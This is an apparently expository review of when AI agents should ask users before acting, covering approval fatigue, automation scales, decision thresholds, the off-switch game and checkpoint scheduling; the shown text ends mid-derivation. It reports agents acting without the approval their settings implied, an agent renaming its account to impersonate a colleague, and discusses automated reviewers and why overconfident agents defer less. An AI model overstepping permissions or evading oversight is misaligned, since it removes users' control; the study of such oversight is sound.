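# Asking the user or letting the machine decide: the limits of confirming every decision

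## Asking, offering options and deciding: the background

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as sending an email, running a command or buying a ticket. A chatbot only produces text and leaves any action to a person. Because an agent acts directly, someone has to decide which of its actions need a person's approval first. The agent can ask its user to choose between options or approve a proposal, or it can decide and act on its own. Asking takes time and attention, and people who face too many questions start approving without reading. Acting without asking is also risky. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points out that agents work under less human oversight than chatbots, which leaves more room for them to misread what the user wants.

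### How one request becomes hundreds of actions

An agent works in a loop. A language model reads the request and writes a call to one tool, for example to run a search, open a file or submit a form. Each tool call is one action. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next call. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or stops to ask a question.

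OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to arrange a business trip to London from March 15 to 18, with meetings near Canary Wharf. The agent has to find a hotel in that area, book flights from San Francisco and ground transport, and pay for everything through a saved travel account. The user has asked for one errand, but to complete it an agent might search for flights, open a dozen results, read the baggage and refund terms, check how far each hotel is from Canary Wharf, log in to the travel account, fill in the passenger's name and pay, then repeat much of that for the hotel and the airport transfer.

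Public counts of such steps come mostly from software development. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 sessions of coding agents from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 for each session that left a log. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents, contains 1,996,558 tool calls, about nine for every message a user typed. Richards and colleagues report that it has nearly 18,000 conversations, which makes roughly 110 calls per conversation. Other work can involve similar numbers of calls. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) counted about 38 per session in workshops for the specialists who maintain biological databases. One of the longest runs in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of extended coding sessions, took more than 1,000 agent steps for 27 user messages.

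Suppose the London trip takes 300 actions and the user spends ten seconds approving each one. The approvals would take 50 minutes, long enough for many people to book the trip themselves. For a task of average length in *AgentLogs*, they would take under eight minutes, and for one with 1,000 steps, about two and three-quarter hours. Ten seconds is probably too short for a refund policy that takes two minutes to read. A user who spends only two seconds on each approval for the London trip finishes in ten minutes but has read almost nothing. This decline in attention as requests repeat, ending in reflexive approval, is called approval fatigue, and researchers measured it in warning systems long before agents existed.

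### Five ways of dividing a decision

For the hotel, the agent could show an option menu, a set of alternatives from which the user picks one, such as three hotels with prices and walking times. The user makes the final choice, but only among the hotels the agent listed. If the agent left out a better one because it misread the map, the user has no way of knowing.

The agent could also choose one hotel and issue a confirmation prompt, which asks a person to approve or refuse one proposed action before it happens. The user has less to read than with a menu, but also less to compare the hotel with, so they may approve a mediocre one because nothing is obviously wrong with it.

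With a standing rule, the user decides in advance whether the machine may take a whole class of actions, must ask first, or must never take them. For a trip to London, the rules might let the machine book any refundable hotel under $300 a night, require it to ask before paying for anything non-refundable, and forbid it to give passport details to anyone except the airline. It is difficult to foresee everything a rule should cover, so a hotel that satisfies the price rule may still be on the wrong side of the river.

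Another arrangement uses an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person before they reach the booking site. It could compare each booking with the original request and block one that doesn't match, such as a hotel next to Heathrow airport. The user is interrupted less often but depends on the judgment of two models.

Finally, the agent can book the hotel and report afterwards. This is the quickest option, and it is reasonable when the user can cancel for free, but much less so for the flight.

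Commercial agents already mix these arrangements, sometimes in ways their users would not expect. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined the permission settings of five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered standing rules, with the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". OpenAI's ChatGPT, in chat mode, required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an automated reviewer that users could switch on. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without permission, which chat mode required.

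The labels were not always reliable either. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner infer that an automated reviewer was making the decision, although the setting implies that a person does. The products are closed and change quickly, so this is an inference about one moment in 2026. Still, users who believe they approve every decision may be wrong.

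### "May I?" and "What do you want?"

A confirmation prompt is easy to confuse with a clarifying question, which an agent asks when a request leaves open what the person wants. "Buy this non-stop ticket for $1,140?" is a confirmation prompt, while "Would you rather fly non-stop, or save money with one change?" is a clarifying question. Saying yes to the prompt approves one purchase, whereas answering the question gives the agent information it lacked and can use in dozens of later actions.

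Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, with the reasons classified by Claude. The agent offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, wanted to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and sought approval before acting in 11%. In another 12%, it requested passwords or other access. The categories can overlap, since a choice between two approaches is often a clarifying question that includes possible answers.

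OpenAI's sample reply to the London request uses both kinds of asking in one message. The agent lists its assumptions: non-stop flights if possible, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total of $4,000, and all reservations complete within 24 hours. It invites corrections and then asks whether to go ahead. The user never mentioned a budget, so the $4,000 is a guess for the user to correct. If the user agrees, the list becomes the scope of autonomy, which is the agreed set of limits on goals, spending, data, tools and time within which the agent may act without asking. OpenAI also makes such a scope a written requirement for its models. One exchange can then replace many prompts, provided that the user reads it.

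Overreach is an action beyond what the person asked for or authorised, even if meant to help. For example, an agent overreaches if it emails the client to move a meeting because a later flight is cheaper. A checkpoint is a point in a long task at which the agent pauses so the person can check the work so far. For the London trip, the natural checkpoint is after the agent has put together a full itinerary and before it pays for anything.

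### A scale of automation from 1978

Engineers were studying this division of labour well before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator at the surface, working from poor images of murky water, would benefit from a computer's help, but it was unclear how much of the job to hand over. They set out ten levels of automation, paraphrased here with the hotel as the example.

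| Level | Who does what | The London hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The person works out and decides everything | The user finds and chooses the hotel |
| 2 | The computer helps by laying out the options | The agent lists hotels near Canary Wharf |
| 3 | The computer also recommends one, which the person can ignore | The agent marks its favourite on the list |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The agent names one hotel, and the user books it or doesn't |
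| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The agent books after a yes |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | The agent will book in an hour unless the user objects |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must tell the person what it did | The agent books and sends a summary |
| 8 | The computer tells the person only on request | The user has to ask which hotel it is |
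| 9 | The computer tells the person only if it decides the person should know | The agent mentions the hotel if something seems unusual |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell | The agent decides that the trip needs a hotel, and may not mention it |

An option menu sits at level 2 or 3, a confirmation prompt at level 5, and acting with a report afterwards at level 7. A standing rule has no single level because it assigns levels to classes of action. "Ask" means level 5, "allow" means level 7 or higher, depending on what the agent reports, and "never" leaves the action to the person. The automated reviewer fits worst, since the scale has only two parties, a person and a computer. To the user, an agent with a reviewer looks like level 7 or above, regardless of how good the reviewer is.

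The scale does not show designers which level to choose. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave no guidance for design, but Sheridan says the original report was never intended to give any.

Giving a whole task one level on the ladder also obscures the differences between its parts. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the ladder in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. An agent could search for fares and compare them almost entirely alone, leave the choice of flight to the user at level 3, and buy the ticket at level 5.

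Most of the 300 actions in the London trip would probably be searches and page views, which belong to gathering, so a user who wanted a say only in the choices and the payments might get five or ten prompts instead of 300. But mistakes in gathering carry into the later stages, and someone who approves only the payment is relying on a series of earlier selections that nobody checked.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present a recent counterpart of the scale, with levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, in order of increasing agent autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, adopts these levels and describes the approver as a user whom the agent consults only in specified risky situations. The main claim of Feng and colleagues is that autonomy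 is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. If that is right, better models alone will not determine how often an agent should ask, though they do make each confirmation prompt less useful, because there are fewer errors to catch.

### What can be undone, and how well a check works

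An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with little effort or expense, and irreversible if nobody can, or only with great effort or expense. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, and the need for a person's approval as a separate choice by the designer. A hotel room with free cancellation is reversible until the deadline passes. A non-refundable ticket can't be refunded even if the user approved the purchase carefully. Sometimes the agent can replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the agent suggests archiving them so that the user can get them back.

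Harmless-looking actions can be irreversible too. Opening a web page changes nothing on the user's computer, but if the address contains a passport number, the site receives that number.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through its programming interface and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task of 300 actions would contain two or three irreversible ones, and approving only those would take about half a minute. I would not apply this rate to travel, or recommend that designers do so.

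Claude classified the calls and saw each one in isolation. Nearly half of them came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, whereas a trip consists largely of purchases. The approach also depends on recognising an irreversible action before it happens, which can fail.

Two numbers describe how well a check works, whether a person or a model does the checking. The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the check stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops or questions. Suppose that 3 of the 300 actions in the London task are bad, and that an automated reviewer stops 2 of them along with 15 of the 297 harmless ones. Its catch rate is 67% and its false-alarm rate is about 5%, but 15 of its 17 stops are needless. When bad actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most interruptions needless.

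In the extreme case, the system asks the user to confirm every action, including all 297 harmless ones, so the false-alarm rate is 100%. The catch rate depends entirely on whether the user is still reading the questions when one of the 3 bad actions comes up.

### The kinds of evidence

We can use theoretical models to calculate when an answer is worth the interruption and how far apart checkpoints should be, but only by assuming how much harm interruptions and errors do and how often errors occur. The longest record of how people respond to repeated questions comes from field studies of security warnings, app permissions and medical alerts. Those systems were much simpler than agents, but the people using them were doing real work and had something to lose.

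Experiments come closer to the present case, though participants usually have less at stake than they would with their own travel account. Researchers can plant bad actions among good ones, so they know exactly which ones a participant missed. They can also vary the number of options or the wording of a prompt to isolate its effect. They can use the same method to measure an automated reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate, at least for that model and those actions.

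Usage data from deployed agents show how often people approve actions, interrupt the agent or turn the prompts off, but seldom whether an approval was wise. Surveys and interviews add what people say they want, which may differ from what they do after dozens of prompts. Incident reports prove that a given failure can happen, though they don't establish how often it does. Written rules from companies and lawmakers record how much authority those institutions are prepared to hand over. Judging whether the limits work requires the other kinds of evidence.

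## Theory: when one question is worth its cost

The simplest case has one person, one proposed action and one question the machine could ask before acting. Decision theorists assign each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the person. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The best choice has the highest expected utility.

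### Horvitz's thresholds

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this method to LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email and calendar program. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Whenever a user opened an email, it estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

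Horvitz put the utilities on a scale from zero to one. The numbers below are invented to show how the method works.

| | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| LookOut asks first | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the first two rows are the only options, LookOut should act when the user almost certainly wants an appointment and stay quiet when the user almost certainly doesn't. The two choices are equally good when the probability that the user wants an appointment equals the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. Here the harm is 0.8 and the benefit is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.8/1.4, or 57%.

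Asking is a little worse than acting if the user wants the appointment, because the user has to answer, but much better if the user doesn't want it. Adding the option to ask replaces the single threshold with two. With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing below 33%, ask between 33% and 75%, and act above 75%. If the question were more annoying, so that both numbers in the last row fell by 0.2, asking would not be the best choice at any probability.

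The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to a user who is concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when LookOut does nothing, which lowers it. LookOut could also do less when it was uncertain. If it couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

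Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Proactive Service Agents* that Horvitz's thresholds are a special case of a more general result. If each option's expected utility is a straight line plotted against the probability, the best option can change only where two lines cross, however many options there are. They also warn against using one fixed threshold for every request, because requests with the same probability can carry very different risks.

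The calculation differs slightly for clarifying questions, because an answer can lead the agent to a better action as well as stop a bad one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, subtract the expected utility of the best action now from that of the best action after an answer. The agent asks only if the difference exceeds the cost of a question. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a traveller prefers a non-stop flight, and that the right kind of flight is worth 10 and the wrong kind 4. Booking the non-stop flight now is worth 7.6 on average and booking after an answer is worth 10, so the question is worth 2.4. If no answer could change the booking, the question would be worth nothing, however unsure the agent was.

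Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, using two models that are now well behind the best. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of calculation to determine when a machine built to serve a person would have an incentive to let that person switch it off.

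In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The robot has only a probability distribution for U. It can act at once, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative.

Write E for an average over the values that U might have. Acting at once is worth E[U], so the best the robot can do without the person is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person lets the good actions through and turns the bad ones into zero. The gain from deferring to the person is therefore:

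E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to the user is never worse than acting at once or switching off, because it keeps the gains of acting and avoids the losses. Suppose an air ticket has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Buying it at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Deferring avoids the possible loss and is worth 9, a gain of 5. If the robot already knew for certain whether the user wanted the ticket, the gain would be zero.

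Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a standard theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. In Horvitz's terms, deferring is a dialogue that places no burden on the user and always gets the right answer. Real confirmation prompts burden users, who sometimes answer wrongly.

The paper's model leaves out the burden of asking but allows for human error. An extreme example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. For less extreme cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, applied to the ticket, this person refuses 27% of the good tickets but approves fewer than 1% of the bad ones. The gain from deferring to them is about 2.5 instead of 5.

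Approval fatigue produces nearly the opposite mistakes. A tired user approves almost everything, including the ticket worth −50. If the user approves everything, deferring has the same value as acting, and any cost of asking makes deferring worse.

Later papers relaxed the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine facing an imperfectly rational person will defer only if it is uncertain what the person wants. An overconfident machine therefore has less reason to ask, even though asking might correct it.

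### A working rule

Adding a cost of asking and a catch rate to the game gives a simple rule for confirmation prompts. The rule is the author's illustration, and all its numbers are invented except one catch rate.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, G the gain if they do and L the loss if they don't. Acting without asking is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Now let c be the cost of asking and d the user's catch rate. Assume for the moment that the user never refuses a wanted action. Asking then keeps the whole gain and removes a share d of the expected loss, at a cost of c. So where acting is better than doing nothing, the agent should ask if:

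(1 − p) × L × d > c

G drops out because an approved action brings the same gain whether or not the agent asked first. The ticket example has p = 0.9, G = 10 and L = 50. Let asking cost 1. The first row compares an attentive user, who catches every bad purchase, with one who catches 13.6%, a rate from an experiment in which people approved an AI agent's actions. The second row repeats the calculation for a ticket that is easy to refund, so an unwanted purchase costs only 5.

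| Loss if unwanted | Act without asking | Ask an attentive user | Ask a user who catches 13.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4 | 8 | 3.68 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.57 |

With the large loss, asking an attentive user doubles the value of the purchase, while asking the inattentive one is slightly worse than not asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the user catches more than 20% of bad purchases. With the small loss, even a perfect answer isn't worth the interruption.

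The catch rate also moves Horvitz's two thresholds. With the large loss and an attentive user, asking is best when p is between 10% and 98%. With the inattentive user, that range shrinks to about 83–85%. Below it the agent should not buy the ticket, and above it the agent should buy without asking. A designer who assumes users are attentive will therefore add far too many prompts if they are actually inattentive.

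The assumption that people never refuse an action they want is generous. If a user mistakenly refuses a share f of wanted purchases, asking also loses p × f × G. For an attentive user who refuses one good ticket in ten, the value of asking falls from 8 to 7.1. Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. The imaginary reviewer for the London trip caught two-thirds of bad actions and blocked about 5% of harmless ones, which would raise the value of the ticket purchase from 4 to about 6.9, before the cost of running it. That is less than an attentive user achieves but much more than an inattentive one does.

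The rule assumes that the user has to live with the result of a mistake, but often the user can correct it afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the action. If the correction takes little time or money, L is smaller, as with the refundable ticket. But the user has to notice the mistake first, and someone who doesn't read confirmation prompts may not read booking summaries either.

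The cost c also has several parts. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, count the interruption from a notification, the time needed to answer and the delay to the task. If an agent has other work to do, it can ask early and continue while it waits, so the delay adds less to c. If other agents have questions for the same person, each question also delays the others, so c depends on how many are already waiting.

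Wang and colleagues also let the agent search for the answer on its own. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a traveller's old bookings show whether they prefer non-stop flights, and that one search finds this information 60% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that the information isn't there. After a few failed searches, asking becomes the better option. The researchers assume that the person always answers correctly, so their results apply to attentive users.

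### Formal and real authority

The catch rate can also be low because the person doesn't know enough to judge, even if they aren't tired. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies this problem in companies. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who signs whatever the engineers propose because she can't evaluate it has formal authority but not real authority.

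In their model, a boss and a subordinate each spend effort finding out which project is best. If the boss succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because it benefits her on average and choosing blindly would be worse. It is therefore rational for her to approve a proposal without understanding it. She keeps the formal power to refuse, but the subordinate has made the decision.

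The model also predicts that the boss will check less when the subordinate is better informed and shares more of the boss's interests. The benefit of checking is proportional to 1 − αe, where e is the probability that the subordinate has found out which project is best and α measures how well the subordinate's favourite project serves the boss. If both are 0.9, the factor is 0.19. If both rise to 0.99, it falls to about 0.02, so checking is only about a tenth as useful. Bosses also check less when they have too many subordinates to spend much time on each project, or when they must decide quickly.

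Similarly, as software agents improve, users have less reason to read each confirmation prompt, so they may catch a smaller share of mistakes even if they don't get tired. But a boss who approves blindly in this model still benefits on average, while users have no such guarantee when a rare mistake can do great harm. Aghion and Tirole also find a benefit in weaker supervision, because subordinates work harder on proposals when the boss is less likely to overrule them. There is no obvious reason to expect software to do the same.

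A menu of options can hide the same loss of control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI advice in companies and argues that a system which selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. An agent that lists three hotels can likewise acquire real authority over the booking while the user makes the final choice.

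According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), real approval requires that the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise the approval may become a formality, and the person may be blamed for an outcome they could not control. A prompt that shows only "Allow this command?" doesn't meet these requirements for anyone who can't understand the command, however carefully they read it.

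Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that has information its operator lacks. The robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way, but the operator can't see this from the floor. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. Asking her would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack is likely to fall.

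The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then infers the hazard from the question and stops the grab. In that case, the robot should ask if the chance that the operator would object exceeds 100/840, or about 12%, which is the working rule with a perfect catch rate. Tong suggests making questions scarce so that they are informative. An agent that asks before every action can't signal danger this way, because its prompt for a dangerous command looks the same as its prompt for a harmless one.

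### Where the numbers come from

To use the rule, a designer needs values for p, L and d, which the theory takes as given. An agent could estimate p, but current evidence suggests that its estimates are too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Telling the agents to look for bugs in the work produced the most accurate probabilities. These figures concern success at a task, and an agent can succeed at a task that the user didn't want done.

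Small errors in p matter a lot when the loss is large. In the ticket example, asking an attentive user is worthwhile if p is 90%. But if the agent overestimates p as 99%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 5 and buys the ticket without asking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but can't serve as a probability until it is recalibrated against actual results. A designer could still use the ranking to have the agent ask about the least certain tenth of actions, but the ranking wouldn't show whether a tenth is the right share.

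The loss L is harder to check. Dong and colleagues set the stakes in their experiments themselves, making a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game. In real use, somebody has to compare on one scale the price of a non-refundable ticket, the embarrassment of a wrongly sent email and the harm from a leaked passport number. The user may also bear only part of the loss, as when an email reveals a colleague's salary.

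One way around this is to let people choose the thresholds. Horvitz let LookOut's users either enter utilities or set the two thresholds directly, and pointed out that a threshold set directly implies a set of utilities. If LookOut can't ask, someone who wants it to act only when there is more than a 90% chance that they want the action is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. Few users would describe their choice that way, and they may not have considered rare but serious mistakes when they made it.

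Experiments can measure d, but the result depends on how often the system asks, because of approval fatigue. The rule treats d as fixed, so each of 300 questions can pass it separately even though asking all of them would make none worthwhile. L also depends on later steps, since an early mistake may spoil them all. For this reason, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's model of single decisions does not extend to long tasks.

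### Whether control has value in itself

In all these models, a question is useful only if the answer might improve the outcome. But some people may want a say even when the agent would have chosen correctly. We can add a benefit v for being asked to the working rule, so that the agent asks if (1 − p) × L × d + v > c. For the refundable ticket and an attentive user, v would have to exceed 0.5 before the agent asked. Surveys give some idea of how much people care about control, but not a value of v for a particular purchase.

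Economists often count such preferences as part of the outcome. Aghion and Tirole mention that employers leave clothing, hairstyles and life outside work to employees, because these choices matter a lot to the employee and little to the company. A user might likewise want to choose a birthday present personally, even if an agent would pick something the recipient liked more.

Even with v added, a large enough expected benefit can outweigh the person's wish to decide. Tang and colleagues reject this trade-off for permission. In their model, the agent first rules out every action that the user has not authorised or that carries too high a risk of severe harm, then compares the utilities of the rest. A record of verified consent determines what the user has authorised, so the agent can't infer permission from similar actions the user accepted before. If the user has not authorised sending a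 passport number to a hotel, the agent may ask for permission but may not send the number without it, however confident it is that the user would agree.

This constraint is a moral or legal commitment that the expected-utility calculation can't establish. It is also easier to apply, because the agent can tell that it lacks permission without accurate values of p and L. But people still have to decide which actions require permission. If the list includes every click, the user faces the same 300 prompts as before and may approve them without reading.

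## Theory: how often to ask during a long task

Long tasks add two considerations to the working rule for a single question. Asking more often can catch early mistakes before they spoil later steps, but it can also cause approval fatigue.

### How mistakes build up

Suppose a task has 30 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without one is 0.9^30, or about 4%. At 99% per step, the chance is 74%. Over the 300 actions of the London trip, a 99% success rate per action gives only a 5% chance of finishing without a mistake, and the agent needs 99.9% to get back to 74%.

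*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to find the longest task that an agent can finish at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, that length is 69 steps if the agent is 99% accurate on each step and 693 if it is 99.9% accurate, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it finish a task ten times as long. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Real models' accuracy varies during a long task, and they sometimes fix their own mistakes.

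Mistakes also tend to come early and go unnoticed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person who checked during those turns would probably have spotted the problem.

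Clarifying questions lose value during a task too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it between 10% and 90% of the way through the expected run. They tested 84 task variants in more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of cases in one tool-use benchmark in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

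| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Input data missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal does almost everything wrong from the start, while one that lacks a data source can do other work first and may find the source itself. A very late answer can be worse than none, but this isn't true of every kind of information after the midpoint, as the paper's summary claims. On a coding benchmark, agents that learned of a missing constraint 90% of the way through the task still succeeded more often than those that never learned of it (68% vs. 56%).

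### The checkpoint model

Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the total time a task takes. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Most participants followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from that point.

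The model assumes that a mistake makes every later step wrong until someone fixes it. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T[i,j] = confirm + P × V[j] + Σ F(m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + V[m − 1])

The first term is the time the user needs to check the result after step j. The second covers the case where every step since the last check is right. The probability of this case, P, is the product of the success rates of steps i + 1 to j. V[j] is the expected time for the rest of the task under the best schedule.

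The sum covers the cases in which something is wrong, with one term for each step m from i + 1 to j. F(m) is the probability that step m was the first mistake. In that case, the user inspects the steps one at a time from i + 1 to m, explains the correction, and waits while the agent redoes steps m to j. V[m − 1] is the expected remaining time after that. The index is m − 1 because the user has verified the steps only up to that point, and the redone steps may contain new mistakes.

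The algorithm finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end of the task. In the paper's example, five steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Each confirmation takes one unit of time, as does each step that the user inspects or the agent redoes. The time for explaining corrections doesn't affect the comparison, because every mistake needs a correction under any schedule.

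The task is finished after step 5, so V[5] = 0. If the user has verified step 4, the next check has to come after step 5. That check adds 1 to the total, and there is a 15% chance of a mistake, which adds 1 for inspecting it, 1 for redoing the work and another V[4] for checking again. So V[4] = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V[4]), which gives 1.53. From step 3, the agent could pause after step 4 and again after step 5, for an expected total of 3.06, or only after step 5, for 2.39, so the single check is better. Repeating this for the earlier steps gives the whole schedule.

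| Last verified step | Best next check | Expected remaining cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The agent should therefore pause after steps 2 and 5. If the first check reveals a mistake in step 2, the agent resumes from step 2 and also pauses after step 3. The user doesn't otherwise need this third check, although the paper's description could be read as adding it in every case.

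The first check comes after step 2 because the first two steps are the least reliable. The chance that both are right is only 49%, and a mistake in either would ruin the other three. Checking after step 1 instead would raise the expected cost to 7.77, since the user would make more checks for little benefit. Waiting until after step 3 would raise it to 8.00, because the user would have more work to inspect and redo. The last three steps are reliable enough to check together. Checking every step would raise the expected cost to 8.96, and checking only at the end would raise it to 9.68.

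### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 participants, who monitored a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. In each domain, every participant worked once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

The checkpoints reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early in the task and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened tasks by 4.5% when it came late.

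However, the researchers planted a mistake in every run they compared. Each participant also did one run without a mistake, but only so that they wouldn't expect one every time. The 13.54% is therefore the time saved when something has gone wrong. In a run without mistakes, the extra checks only add time. At the success rates the researchers used to set the schedules, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, so the average saving in real use would be smaller.

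The study also had no condition in which participants approved every step, so it can't show that checkpoints are better than constant confirmation. The researchers compared the two only in simulations, where they varied how likely the agent was to pause after each step. Tasks took longest with very few or very many checks, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best random one. But the simulated users never overlooked a mistake, however often the agent asked.

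### Better agents need fewer checkpoints

The simulated agents got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right. Zhou and colleagues chose these rates partly to match benchmarks on which agents completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks. Agents in late 2026 are much more reliable, so the study's schedules would interrupt users too often.

The model schedules fewer checks as accuracy rises. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower. The number of checks fell quickly once accuracy passed 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end was enough. In the five-step example, one check at the end is already the best schedule if each step succeeds 95% of the time.

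A rough formula, which is the author's approximation, shows how the gap grows. With a gap of n steps, the user spends one confirmation on every n steps, and a mistake means inspecting and redoing about half the gap. Balancing the two gives:

best gap ≈ √(2 × confirmation time / (error rate × (inspection time + redo time)))

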